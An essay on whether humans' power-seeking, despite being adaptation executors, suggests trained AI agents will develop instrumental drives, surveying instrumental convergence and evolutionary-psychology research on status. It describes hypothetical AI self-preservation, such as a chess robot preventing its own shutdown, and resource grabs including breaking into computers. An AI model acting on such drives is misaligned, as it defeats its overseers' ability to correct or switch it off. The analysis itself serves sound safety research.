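# Humans as Adaptation Executors Who Still Seek Power, and What This Suggests About Trained AI Agents

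## The argument and the ideas behind it

Evolutionary psychology studies the human mind as a product of natural selection. A common view in the field is that people are adaptation executors: they act on mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as hunger, fear and a liking for sweet food, but do not aim at reproduction itself. Yet people also pursue rank, money and influence in settings their ancestors never met. This matters for artificial intelligence because training, like natural selection, keeps whatever responses did well. An AI agent trained this way might seek power as people do, or it might lack whatever makes people seek it.

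A surgeon who wants no children might work for thirty years to become head of a hospital department, covering night shifts, publishing papers and sitting on committees that bore her. A wish for descendants cannot explain the effort. Perhaps she inherited a liking for admiration, much as she inherited a liking for sugar. Perhaps teachers and senior colleagues praised her ambition so often that it became a habit. Or she may have worked out that the head of department decides which operations the hospital offers, and she has strong views about that. All three explanations may be true, but they have different implications for an AI agent. An inherited liking for admiration is poor evidence about a machine without ancestors, but anything that can reason could reason about who controls which operations are offered.

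### Fitness, heuristics and planning

An organism's fitness is its genetic contribution to later generations, including through its effect on relatives' reproduction. Helping to raise a nephew counts towards the surgeon's fitness, but her promotion counts only if it leads to more surviving kin. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce in the conditions they lived in.

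Adaptations work through stand-ins for fitness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls these stand-ins "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. A vicarious selector is an internal test that rejects a bad action before the action can reduce an animal's fitness. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry is responding to the taste and doesn't need to know about poison. The test can fail, because some poisonous fruits taste sweet.

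Many such tests provide the input to heuristics, which are inherited or learned rules that prompt an action in certain situations without the agent working out all its consequences. In a very simple case, a moving bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer, and keeps doing so until it is heading towards the food.

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing them with what is wanted. Pulling a hand back from a thorn takes only a reflex, whereas Heylighen's example of planning is an animal that sees a thorny bush, imagines stepping into it and walks round. In people the two work together. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that evolution installed hunger and left the hungry person to work out specific behaviours, such as opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

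Learning can also produce heuristics within a single lifetime. In reinforcement learning, which engineers use to train AI systems, actions followed by reward become more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?* that in the "model-free" form, the system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its internal parameters, so that it comes to associate each kind of situation with the actions that were rewarded there. These associations can be read as heuristics. Reward shapes them but need not become a goal of the system, just as fitness shaped the surgeon's appetites without becoming her ambition. Below, a "trained agent" is an AI system whose tendency to act over many steps came from training and was not written by hand.

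### Power, and what people want it for

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, position or control over others. Status is the respect and deference that others give a person, and wealth is a stock of money and property. The three are easy to confuse because people who have one often have the others. A retired professor of surgery may be respected throughout a hospital but have no say in its appointments. The manager who schedules operations there has power over the surgeons but may have little status among them. Wealth is one source of power, but an heir whose trustees control the money can be rich and have little power.

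The surgeon's thirty years of hard work towards a post with both a grand title and a budget don't show whether she wants admiration or wants to decide which operations the hospital offers. It would become clear if the hospital made her choose between the title and the budget, because she would take the title for admiration and the budget for control over operations.

A final goal is wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is wanted because it helps to achieve something else. The same goal can be both. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that people seem to value their own survival for its own sake, although staying alive is also useful for nearly everything else they want. People may also want power both for its own sake and for what it helps them achieve, and how much they want it for each reason matters a great deal for any comparison with machines.

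### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few goals, such as surviving and gaining resources, are useful for achieving almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He listed drives to improve themselves, protect their goals, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

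The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro explained that the robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. His later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), argues that if more resources help the robot play better chess, it should try to get more. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro wrote that the robot could use computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and that nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing a bank to get them.

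The reasoning rests on expected utility. A utility function *u* gives each possible outcome *o* a number for how desirable it is, and the agent picks the action *a* with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chess robot would win 1,000 more games if left running and none if unplugged, and that the chance of unplugging is 10 percent. Its expected total is 900 wins. An action that cuts the chance to 5 percent raises the total to 950, so the robot takes that action unless it means giving up more than 50 wins. The utility function doesn't include survival, which has value to the robot only because it leads to more wins.

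Omohundro also gave a reason to expect powerful systems to end up choosing this way. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. Markets and natural selection tend to remove such flaws, but only when a competitor is currently exploiting them. A system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to look for all its flaws, and at the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

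Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the thesis its name and its standard form. It holds that some instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Few would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, yet filing taxes serves almost anyone's goals by keeping them out of trouble.

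Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers made it central, since survival, resources, information and better thinking can all count as ways of being able to do more.

Both versions of the thesis concern agents that plan towards a fixed goal, which is a natural place for the case to begin. The fact that money would be useful to an agent does not by itself move the agent to get any. A planner acts on that usefulness because it predicts what money would do for its goal, compares that with the alternatives and chooses accordingly. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and expects more intelligent agents to be better at spotting what is useful to them. The goal also has to last, because resources gathered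 today help today's goal only if the agent still has that goal when it spends them. If an agent plans and its goal lasts, an observer can predict that it will seek resources without knowing what the resources are for.

In a talk, Omohundro considered systems of any internal design, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, but defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. Tarsney, in a formal treatment, likewise assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". People fit this assumption loosely at best. Bostrom remarks that they often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and may not know precisely what those goals are.

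In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation joins. The first is that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the degree of pursuit matters too, since most people want some money, fewer would do serious harm to others for it, and hardly anyone sets out to rule the world.

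### The argument in four premises

Humans matter here because they seem to pursue power without being planners of the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom described. If that is so, the drives might not depend on a fixed goal at all, and an AI system assembled from learned habits could have them too. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans are adaptation executors.
2. Humans seek power and resources across many contexts.
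3. They do so for reasons that apply to capable minds in general.
4. Trained agents share the features those reasons depend on.

Conclusion: trained agents built from heuristics will tend to develop broad instrumental drives.

A broad instrumental drive is a tendency to gain power or resources across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The conclusion about this tendency does not establish how far an agent would go to gain power or resources, so Thorstad's question of degree applies to AI agents as much as to people.

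The first premise would be false if people tracked fitness and changed their behaviour whenever the old proxies for it stopped working. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, which takes the idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, uses food as a test case. If taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Likewise, the surgeon would lose interest in the department once she saw that it would leave her without descendants. If people worked this way, their pursuit of power would be another case of planning towards a fixed goal, and we would learn nothing new from it about minds made of heuristics.

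Premise 2 fails if only a few people or societies pursue power, or if people pursue it only in situations much like ancestral ones. It also fails if people want only the regard of others and gain power as a by-product. Wanting a pay rise and wanting to govern a country are both ways of seeking power, so a stronger reading of the premise needs more evidence.

The third premise holds only if a good part of human power-seeking comes from something that could also apply to AI agents, such as learning or reasoning that power helps, rather than from human ancestry. Heylighen traces power-seeking to ancestry, arguing that natural selection made animals compete for scarce resources, that competition in groups produced dominance hierarchies, and that the same instinct for dominance explains why people compete for wealth, power and status. Bostrom's remarks partly support this view, since they trace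 much of human acquisitiveness to social concerns such as status, mates and friends, but Bostrom warns against concluding that a superintelligence with no social rivals would be content with little. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that some of them might want to because they have learned, as a heuristic, that power over others serves their personal goals.

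Whether premise 4 is false of a given agent depends on why people seek power, the question raised by premise 3. If people seek power because they plan over long periods, the premise is false of agents that do not. If they seek it because they have been rewarded all their lives for getting ahead, the premise is false of agents whose training never rewarded anything similar. Heylighen rejects this premise too, arguing that AI systems take their goals from users, and that developers and markets select them for usefulness, which favours submissiveness over rivalry. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect highly capable systems to plan, because planning is a very flexible way to solve problems. But they allow that systems may be less prone to extreme power-seeking if they run on context-bound heuristics or have goals with a clear end point.

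In public debate, people often accept or reject the last two premises together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Among guests optimistic about existential risk, they found six chains of reasoning in which AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do such harm because it is designed, not evolved. In a related argument, the philosopher Maarten Boudry treats natural selection as a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, but says instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and wanting are connected (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026).

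Even if one of the premises were false, trained agents could still come to seek power in another way. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's proposal that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire instincts for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources, much as animals did.

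## Executing adaptations without maximizing fitness

The standard wording of the first premise comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." The claim is that a person's behaviour is caused by inherited mechanisms together with the circumstances the person encounters. Selection acted on earlier generations and can't adjust anyone's behaviour to their present situation. Some of the mechanisms pursue goals, but Tooby and Cosmides expected these to be goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They thought that probably no computing system could even have the goal of leaving as many offspring as possible.

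Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. A researcher who believes that people maximize fitness would ask how the salt helps Susan leave descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what salt preference people inherited, and how it matched the body's needs and the chances of finding salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago.

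The taste for sugar is a clearer example, because it now often does harm. Sweetness receptors on the tongue prompt a person to want more of what they have just eaten. Among people who often went hungry, those who sought out ripe fruit and honey got more calories and left more children. Sweets and soft drinks now set off the same receptors in people who already eat too much, and still taste good after a doctor has explained the danger. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calls the taste for sugar an adaptation "whether or not it is currently adaptive".

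Saccharin is an even clearer example. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, point out that it provides a sensation that once reliably indicated food value, without the food value. People who put it in their coffee know it lacks food value, and many choose it for that reason.

Symons gives another example from fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals there. The anthropologist R. C. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day to get enough to smoke for twelve hours. The habit ruined their health. Heavy smokers also passed up chances to earn food and goods, and men with more goods were more likely to have wives. Symons thinks evolutionists don't need to explain this away,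 because they never had any reason to expect smoking to raise fitness.

### The dispute over striving for fitness

Both 1990 papers replied to an essay by the anthropologist Paul Turke, who defended research that studied human customs by counting offspring. One such study, by J. H. and S. J. Crook, compared Tibetans who married polyandrously (several men sharing one wife) with those who did not, and concluded that the custom raised fitness in certain conditions, including landed estates, inheritance by the eldest son, monasteries and taxes. Symons objected that none of these had existed long enough for selection to shape a response to them, so we could learn almost nothing from the offspring counts about the minds that produced the custom.

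Some of these researchers made specific claims about how the mind produces adaptive behaviour. Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that people can read their social surroundings and determine "the behavioral strategy that will maximize inclusive fitness", where "inclusive" means that relatives' offspring count too. Turke, following the biologist Richard Alexander, proposed more modestly that consciousness lets people rehearse social situations in their imagination. He thought this ability was general enough to keep behaviour adaptive even as culture kept producing new situations.

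Tooby and Cosmides accepted that people plan and that planning let humans settle in new habitats, but they disputed what the plans are for. A planner needs some way to recognize success, and it can't use fitness, because fitness depends on events years or generations after the act. It has to rely on signs that accompanied fitness in the past. Tooby and Cosmides quoted William Irons for the view that evolution has produced "a conscious striving for intermediate goals", such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. Irons had co-edited a collection that Symons counts among the offspring-counting work, so the two camps agreed more on this point than their quarrel suggests.

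Tooby and Cosmides also conceded that humans as a whole have reproduced very successfully, growing from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years. But better farming and medicine may account for all of that growth, and such a large total would hide many mechanisms that had stopped working. Where behaviour still raises fitness, they treat the match between the two as something to explain. They compare it to the matching coastlines of Africa and the Americas, which puzzled geographers until plate tectonics explained them.

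Their most ambitious argument was that a mind able to maximize fitness in every environment could not exist, even in principle. Any decision rule relies on cues, and what a cue means depends on the environment. For most of our ancestors, growing up closely with another child was good evidence that the child was a sibling, and people seem to lose sexual interest in anyone they grew up with like this. On Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups, the same response put them off suitable partners. Across all possible environments, a cue could mean anything, so it would carry no information and the rule would have to choose at random.

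This argument proves less than its proponents wanted. Turke claimed only that human thinking is general enough for the environments people live in, and those have a great deal in common. Today, somebody who has read a biology textbook can also decide to leave as many descendants as possible and plan accordingly, though hardly anybody does.

### Why selection favours intermediate wants

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) offers an economic explanation for why selection didn't produce people who care only about descendants. It shows that a creature with a full understanding of the world would do best to value only descendants. People lack that understanding, and their liking for particular things, such as food and sex, makes up for part of what they don't know.

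People could not have learned from their own experience which behaviors lead to more children. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance that twenty encounters produce no births is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so about two out of three people who tried to learn this way whether sex produces children would see no sign of it. Learning which foods make for healthy births would take far longer, and several generations may pass between famines. Selection, by contrast, works on the results of a vast number of lives. People differed slightly in how much they liked a food, those differences affected how many children they had, and the strength of liking that led to the most children became common.

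Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies the same puzzle as a "bandit problem", in which an individual repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Robson finds that individuals whose utility function reflects their rate of producing expected offspring can adapt quickly to any set of payoffs, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. As Samuelson and Swinkels explain the idea, people who valued only descendants would have too few results to learn from, whereas people who enjoy certain nutrients get a result from every meal. They inherit the desire for those nutrients and learn from their surroundings how to satisfy it. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore useful distinctions from other evolutionary work, and that including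 them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Even on that picture, having too few results to learn from would be a problem.

Samuelson and Swinkels's own model is simple enough to work through. A woman finds some food, and either eats it or leaves it. If she eats it, she survives long enough to reproduce with probability *p*, and if she leaves it, with probability *q*. Selection favours eating whenever the true gain, Δ = *p* − *q*, is above zero. But she can't observe *p* or *q*, and has only an estimate of the gain, δ. Let survival be worth 1 to her, and let the pleasure of eating be worth *y*. She then eats whenever

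*y* + δ > 0

If she takes no pleasure in eating, *y* is zero and she relies on her estimate alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that in ancestral conditions her estimate is always 0.15 too low, because after some good years she doesn't realize that a famine may still come. Suppose also that her inherited taste for the food is worth 0.15.

| Situation | *p* (eats) | *q* (leaves it) | True gain Δ | Her estimate δ | Estimate plus taste |
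|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral, food safe to take (80% of occasions) | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Ancestral, a rival guards the food (20%) | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Modern, food plentiful | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

Without the taste, she never eats the food, and 600 of 1,000 women like her survive to reproduce. With the taste, she eats when the food is safe but still keeps away when a rival guards it, and the number rises to 680. Then famines end, and extra food becomes slightly harmful. Her estimate of −0.05, which used to be wrong, is now right, but the taste outweighs it and she eats. Knowing that the food is bad for her doesn't stop her, because the estimate already includes that knowledge. Of 1,000 women with the taste, 550 now survive to reproduce, compared with 600 without it.

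More accurate beliefs would have served our ancestors better than a taste for carrots, but they are much harder to evolve. People vary in how much they like carrots, and selection can favour those whose tastes leave them better fed, however complicated the chemistry is. Evolving a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effects would take trial and error over a vastly larger range of possible changes. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that a summary of what we know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

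Their model also implies a limit on how many tastes natural selection needed to build in. An innate taste for something is useful only to the extent that people fail to understand its value. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. The same may be true of rank. If our ancestors could see that respected people ate better, hunger and a little foresight would have made them want respect, and a built-in liking for it would have added less.

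How much people want something can also depend on whether it is in front of them. Cashews are harder to resist on a coffee table than in the pantry, and Samuelson and Swinkels think this may have been useful. A hunter can judge fairly well whether today's hunt is too dangerous, so a desire for meat strong enough to override that judgement would get hunters killed. A hunter's judgement that it is safe to skip a meal is less reliable, because famine is hard to foresee. A desire that grows when meat is within reach suits both decisions, since it is weaker when deciding whether to hunt and stronger when deciding whether to eat. On this account, not every lapse of self-control comes from a mismatch between ancient tastes and modern life.

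### Wealth, rank and number of children

If people maximized fitness, those with money to spare would use it to have more children, as high-ranking men do in many small-scale societies. The main test of the first premise in humans is whether rich people in modern societies do the same.

In *Social versus Reproductive Success* (1986), Daniel Vining reviewed the evidence and found that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success and measured ability generally had fewer children. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. The exception to this pattern was a generation that had its children while birth rates were rising, between about 1935 and 1960, and Vining noted that defenders of the fitness view usually cited that generation.

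Tooby and Cosmides drew on this research and added a comparison with the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged more than ten children. The Hutterites had done this for years, yet almost no outsiders showed any interest in copying them. Tooby and Cosmides also liked a suggestion by Turke and Patricia Draper that prosperous women who live far from their relatives may feel poor. In ancestral conditions, having many helpful relatives was a good sign that a woman could support another child, and money in the bank may not produce the same feeling.

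Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 in *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (2012). Small families and high social position predicted better education and higher income among descendants across four generations, but neither predicted more descendants. Small families brought the greatest socioeconomic benefit where the family already had a high position. These results count against a possible defence of the fitness view, that rich parents have few children to give each a better start and so end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren than larger families.

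Later work complicates Vining's finding, at least for men. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet's *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (2008) used a survey that follows people born in Britain in one week of March 1958. Men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poorer men were more likely to be childless, while women with higher incomes had fewer. Martin Kolk's *The Relationship between Life-Course Accumulated Income and Childbearing of Swedish Men and Women Born 1940–70* (2022) used Swedish administrative registers to add up income over most of people's working lives, which avoids judging someone by one unusual year. Among men, the number of children rose steadily with income in every generation studied. Among women, the link changed from negative in the older generations to positive in the younger ones.

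The claim that richer people have fewer children is therefore no longer safe. But a positive link between men's wealth and their number of children doesn't show that richer men are trying to have descendants. Money may make it easier to find a partner, which would fit the British finding about childless men, and fatherhood may lead some men to earn more. Symons had already warned against inferring motives or functions from such correlations. For example, even if fever evolved to fight infection, people with high fevers may have fewer children than people without fevers, because they are ill.

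People's deliberate choices are better evidence. Symons observes that most people in industrial societies choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because some couples with ordinary incomes raise very large families. Swedes in the generations Kolk studied had about two children on average, and the rich could have fed many more. A rise from slightly under two children among poorer Swedes to slightly over two among richer ones is compatible with almost nobody maximizing fitness.

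### Two descriptions of the same creature

One objection to the claim that people execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness is that they can do both, just as a chess program executes instructions and also searches for winning positions. On this view, people work by executing adaptations, and maximizing fitness explains why they work that way. A person who eats too much cake is still a fitness maximizer, but one whose expectations no longer fit the world.

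Tooby and Cosmides allow that it can be useful to think of organisms as maximizers, as long as nobody mistakes the metaphor for a fact about their minds. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person can be both an adaptation executor and a maximizer. Selection settles on the value of *y* that gives the most survivors, and a woman then maximizes her utility, which includes *y*, rather than maximizing fitness.

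Fitness maximizers and adaptation executors can behave differently when they learn that a behaviour no longer leads to reproduction. A chess program chooses moves by calculating how good each position is, so its moves change if a programmer corrects an error in the calculation. A couple who use contraception have no such error to correct, because they use it knowing that they would probably have a child without it. To describe them as fitness maximizers with mistaken expectations, we would have to credit them with a belief that they don't hold. If we stretched the theory of fitness maximization to cover this couple, it would be compatible with any behaviour and so couldn't be used to predict what people do.

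Symons uses Turke's chess comparison to argue against the fitness view. A mind whose only rule was to maximize the number of its offspring would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which is correct but doesn't help in choosing a move.

### Specialized and general abilities

Tooby and Cosmides combined the executor claim with a claim about how the mind is organized. They held that it contains hundreds or thousands of specialized mechanisms, for things like learning a language, choosing a mate and feeling sexual jealousy, and that general learning abilities are too weak to manage without them. Many critics who accept that the mind evolved reject this second claim.

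The most famous evidence comes from a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see four two-sided cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". The right answer is the card showing P and the card showing that Q is false. With abstract letters, most people miss the second card. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be over eighteen, and see that the under-age customer needs checking. Cosmides attributed the difference to an inherited mechanism for catching people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought people learn general patterns of permission and obligation from everyday experience.

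Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that the experiments could not decide between these explanations. Cosmides had stretched "cost" to include meeting any requirement, which left little difference between the two theories. For example, you may give blood only on the condition that you are HIV-negative, but being HIV-negative is not a cost. Later experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found that the results depended on whether people took the viewpoint of someone who could be cheated. This partly supported Cosmides, though Gigerenzer and Hug noted that one could arrive at the idea of a cheat-detecting ability without any evolutionary theory.

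According to Lloyd, Cosmides then appealed to evolution to support what the experiments had not shown. Cosmides reasoned that selection would have produced a specialized mechanism for each important recurring problem. This assumes that the problems stayed the same, that selection on them was strong, and that each had only one solution. Lloyd finds no evidence offered for any of these assumptions. People may instead have evolved an ability to learn how to deal with one another, with results that depend heavily on their upbringing. Other primates learn complex social skills with very little explicit teaching, so a skill that nobody teaches people isn't necessarily innate.

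The philosopher David Buller makes a similar case in *Adapting Minds* (2005), arguing that the important adaptation is the brain's capacity to shape itself to its surroundings. Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald take a middle position in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2005). They hold that general intelligence evolved alongside specialized mechanisms, as a fallible but powerful way to reach evolved goals in situations that our ancestors had not faced repeatedly.

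That last position looks the most plausible, and Tooby and Cosmides are closer to it than their rhetoric suggests, since they accept both planning and some general mechanisms. The executor claim doesn't depend on which position is right. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, a learner needs cues that distinguish success from failure. A child with very few specialized mechanisms and a huge capacity to learn would still be an adaptation executor if selection had determined what feels good and bad to the child.

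Premise 1 therefore holds as a claim about what people want. Past selection shaped some of their wants, they learned others from those, and very few people have fitness as a goal. But the premise is false if it means that people only follow narrow rules triggered by familiar situations. Even Symons, one of the strongest critics of the fitness view, calls the human organism "an active assessor and planner".

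The surgeon may want her promotion because she inherited a desire for status. Symons includes status among the things people basically seek, though he offers the list as a description, not a tested hypothesis. She may equally have inherited only simpler likings and worked out that a promotion would help her satisfy them. She is an adaptation executor either way, so the first premise can't show that her pursuit of power comes from heuristics rather than planning.

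## How widely people seek status, wealth and power

Premise 2 is that humans seek power and resources across many contexts. Most of the relevant research is about status, which is different from both, and writers on human nature often use evidence about status and evidence about power or resources interchangeably.

High rank also comes in two kinds. A person has dominance when others give way out of fear, and prestige when they give way out of respect. Junior doctors may follow one consultant's orders because he ruins the careers of people who cross him, and another's because she is usually right.

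### The desire for respect

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed studies from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics, public health and organizational research. They defined status as respect and deference that people give freely, which makes it the same as prestige, and tried to exclude studies of dominance and power.

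They set four conditions for calling a motive fundamental, as opposed to a mere want such as a child's wish for ice cream:

1. Having or lacking status must affect people's long-term well-being and health, and not only their mood.
2. The motive must lead to many kinds of goal-directed behaviour in many settings.
3. It must not be a by-product of some other motive.
4. It must appear in people of different cultures, genders, ages and personalities, though not equally strongly in all of them.

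For the first condition, they relied on studies in which people rated their own or others' standing in friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods. People with more status were happier, with an average standardized coefficient of 0.45. One study followed business students into their first jobs and found that their happiness rose or fell with their standing among the people around them. In another, researchers gave 106 volunteers a cold virus and kept them in quarantine for five days. Those with lower standing in their communities were more likely to develop an infection.

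The evidence on behaviour is more varied. In laboratory games, people give more to a common fund when others can see what they give. A study of killings between men in Detroit found that they typically began with something trivial, such as an argument over a pool table, in which one man felt slighted by the other. In a survey of 1,500 British office workers, seven out of ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title.

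For the third condition, Anderson and colleagues considered one rival explanation, that people want status only because they want to be liked. Status still predicted happiness, self-esteem and depression after researchers controlled for how well liked a person was. But people might also want status for its rewards, among which the review lists influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources. Someone who wanted status only for those rewards could meet all four conditions. The review therefore gives good evidence that the desire for status is separate from the desire to be liked, but much weaker evidence that people want status for its own sake.

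The evidence covers many cultures but is thin. The psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that those who felt respected were happier, in every region of the world. But they asked whether people felt treated with respect and proud of something, and friends who regard one another as equals could all answer yes. Other studies found that employees of higher rank were more satisfied in nine countries, including Israel, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, but higher rank usually brings more pay and authority too.

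Anderson and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women in the desire for status, and they found effects of status in schoolchildren as well as adults. They also conclude that the desire operates across personalities, though they offer less evidence for this. They call the cross-cultural research scant. Their review makes it reasonable to accept that nearly everyone wants respect, but it is weaker evidence that nearly everyone wants to rank above other people.

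### Enough respect, or more than others get

*Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) examines whether people want only a decent amount of respect or more respect than others get. Everyone in a group could have a decent amount at once, but if people want more than others get, somebody is always dissatisfied and has a reason to compete.

Their experiment used 226 undergraduates in groups of five. The students filled in a personality questionnaire, then rated one another's status from made-up summaries of the results. The researchers then showed each student made-up ratings from the group, in which the student's own status was either 4 or 6 out of 7 and the others' was either 4 or 6. Finally, the students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

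Students felt better when their own status was high, and also when other people's was low. Among students who were told they had a 6, those whose companions had a 4 reported higher well-being than those whose companions also had a 6, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth went too far in concluding from this that people don't care at all about their absolute level of respect. A comparison of about 110 people can easily miss a modest difference, and their own second study suggests that people do care about it.

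In that study, 715 people whom they recruited online each chose between two imaginary groups. In group A, the respondent's status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In group B, everyone else's would average 4, and the respondent's own status varied from one version of the question to another. If *x* is a person's own status and *x̄* the average status of the others, the weight γ that the person gives to relative standing is

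γ = ln(*x*<sub>A</sub> / *x*<sub>B</sub>) / ln(*x̄*<sub>A</sub> / *x̄*<sub>B</sub>)

for someone who finds the two groups equally attractive. A γ of 0 means caring only about one's own level, and a γ of 1 means caring only about how it compares with other people's. For example, someone who would just accept a fall from 5 to 4.08 in return for the others falling from 6 to 4 has a γ of ln(5/4.08) / ln(6/4), or about 0.5.

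| Own status in group B | γ of a person who is indifferent | Share choosing group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

The average γ was 0.52, so respondents gave relative and absolute standing about equal weight. Respondents differed considerably. In the first version of the question, which kept the respondent's own status the same in both groups, a quarter preferred the group in which the others ranked above them. Narcissists were no more competitive than other respondents.

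Respondents to a survey like this have to imagine a score that nobody has ever received, and Anderson and Hildreth suspect that some played down their wish to rank highest. An earlier experiment avoided both problems by using real money. In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler gave 80 American students 30 cards each and put them in groups of four. Spending more cards in the first round raised a player's chance of winning it, but only the winner's unspent cards counted towards a $20 prize in the second round. In one version of the game, the experimenters announced the first-round winner and encouraged the others to congratulate him or her.

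Average spending rose from 16.09 cards to 17.72 when players had a chance at applause. If all four players spend the average number, each can expect to earn about $2.32 without applause and $2.05 with it, so a chance at applause cost about 27 cents. The whole increase came from the men, whose average rose from 16.68 cards to 19.70, while the women's hardly changed. Huberman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the women cared less about status in general or only about applause. In a later study that Anderson and colleagues cite, people in five countries gave up money for applause, though the amount varied by country.

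### Respect and fear as routes to rank

Researchers disagree about whether people can gain lasting rank by frightening others. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, tested this with a list of 240 traits, actions and events, such as being physically strong, doing charity work and being unreliable. In 14 countries, including China, Eritrea, Estonia and Zimbabwe, 2,751 people rated how much each item would raise or lower a man's or woman's status among peers. Separately, 425 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them.

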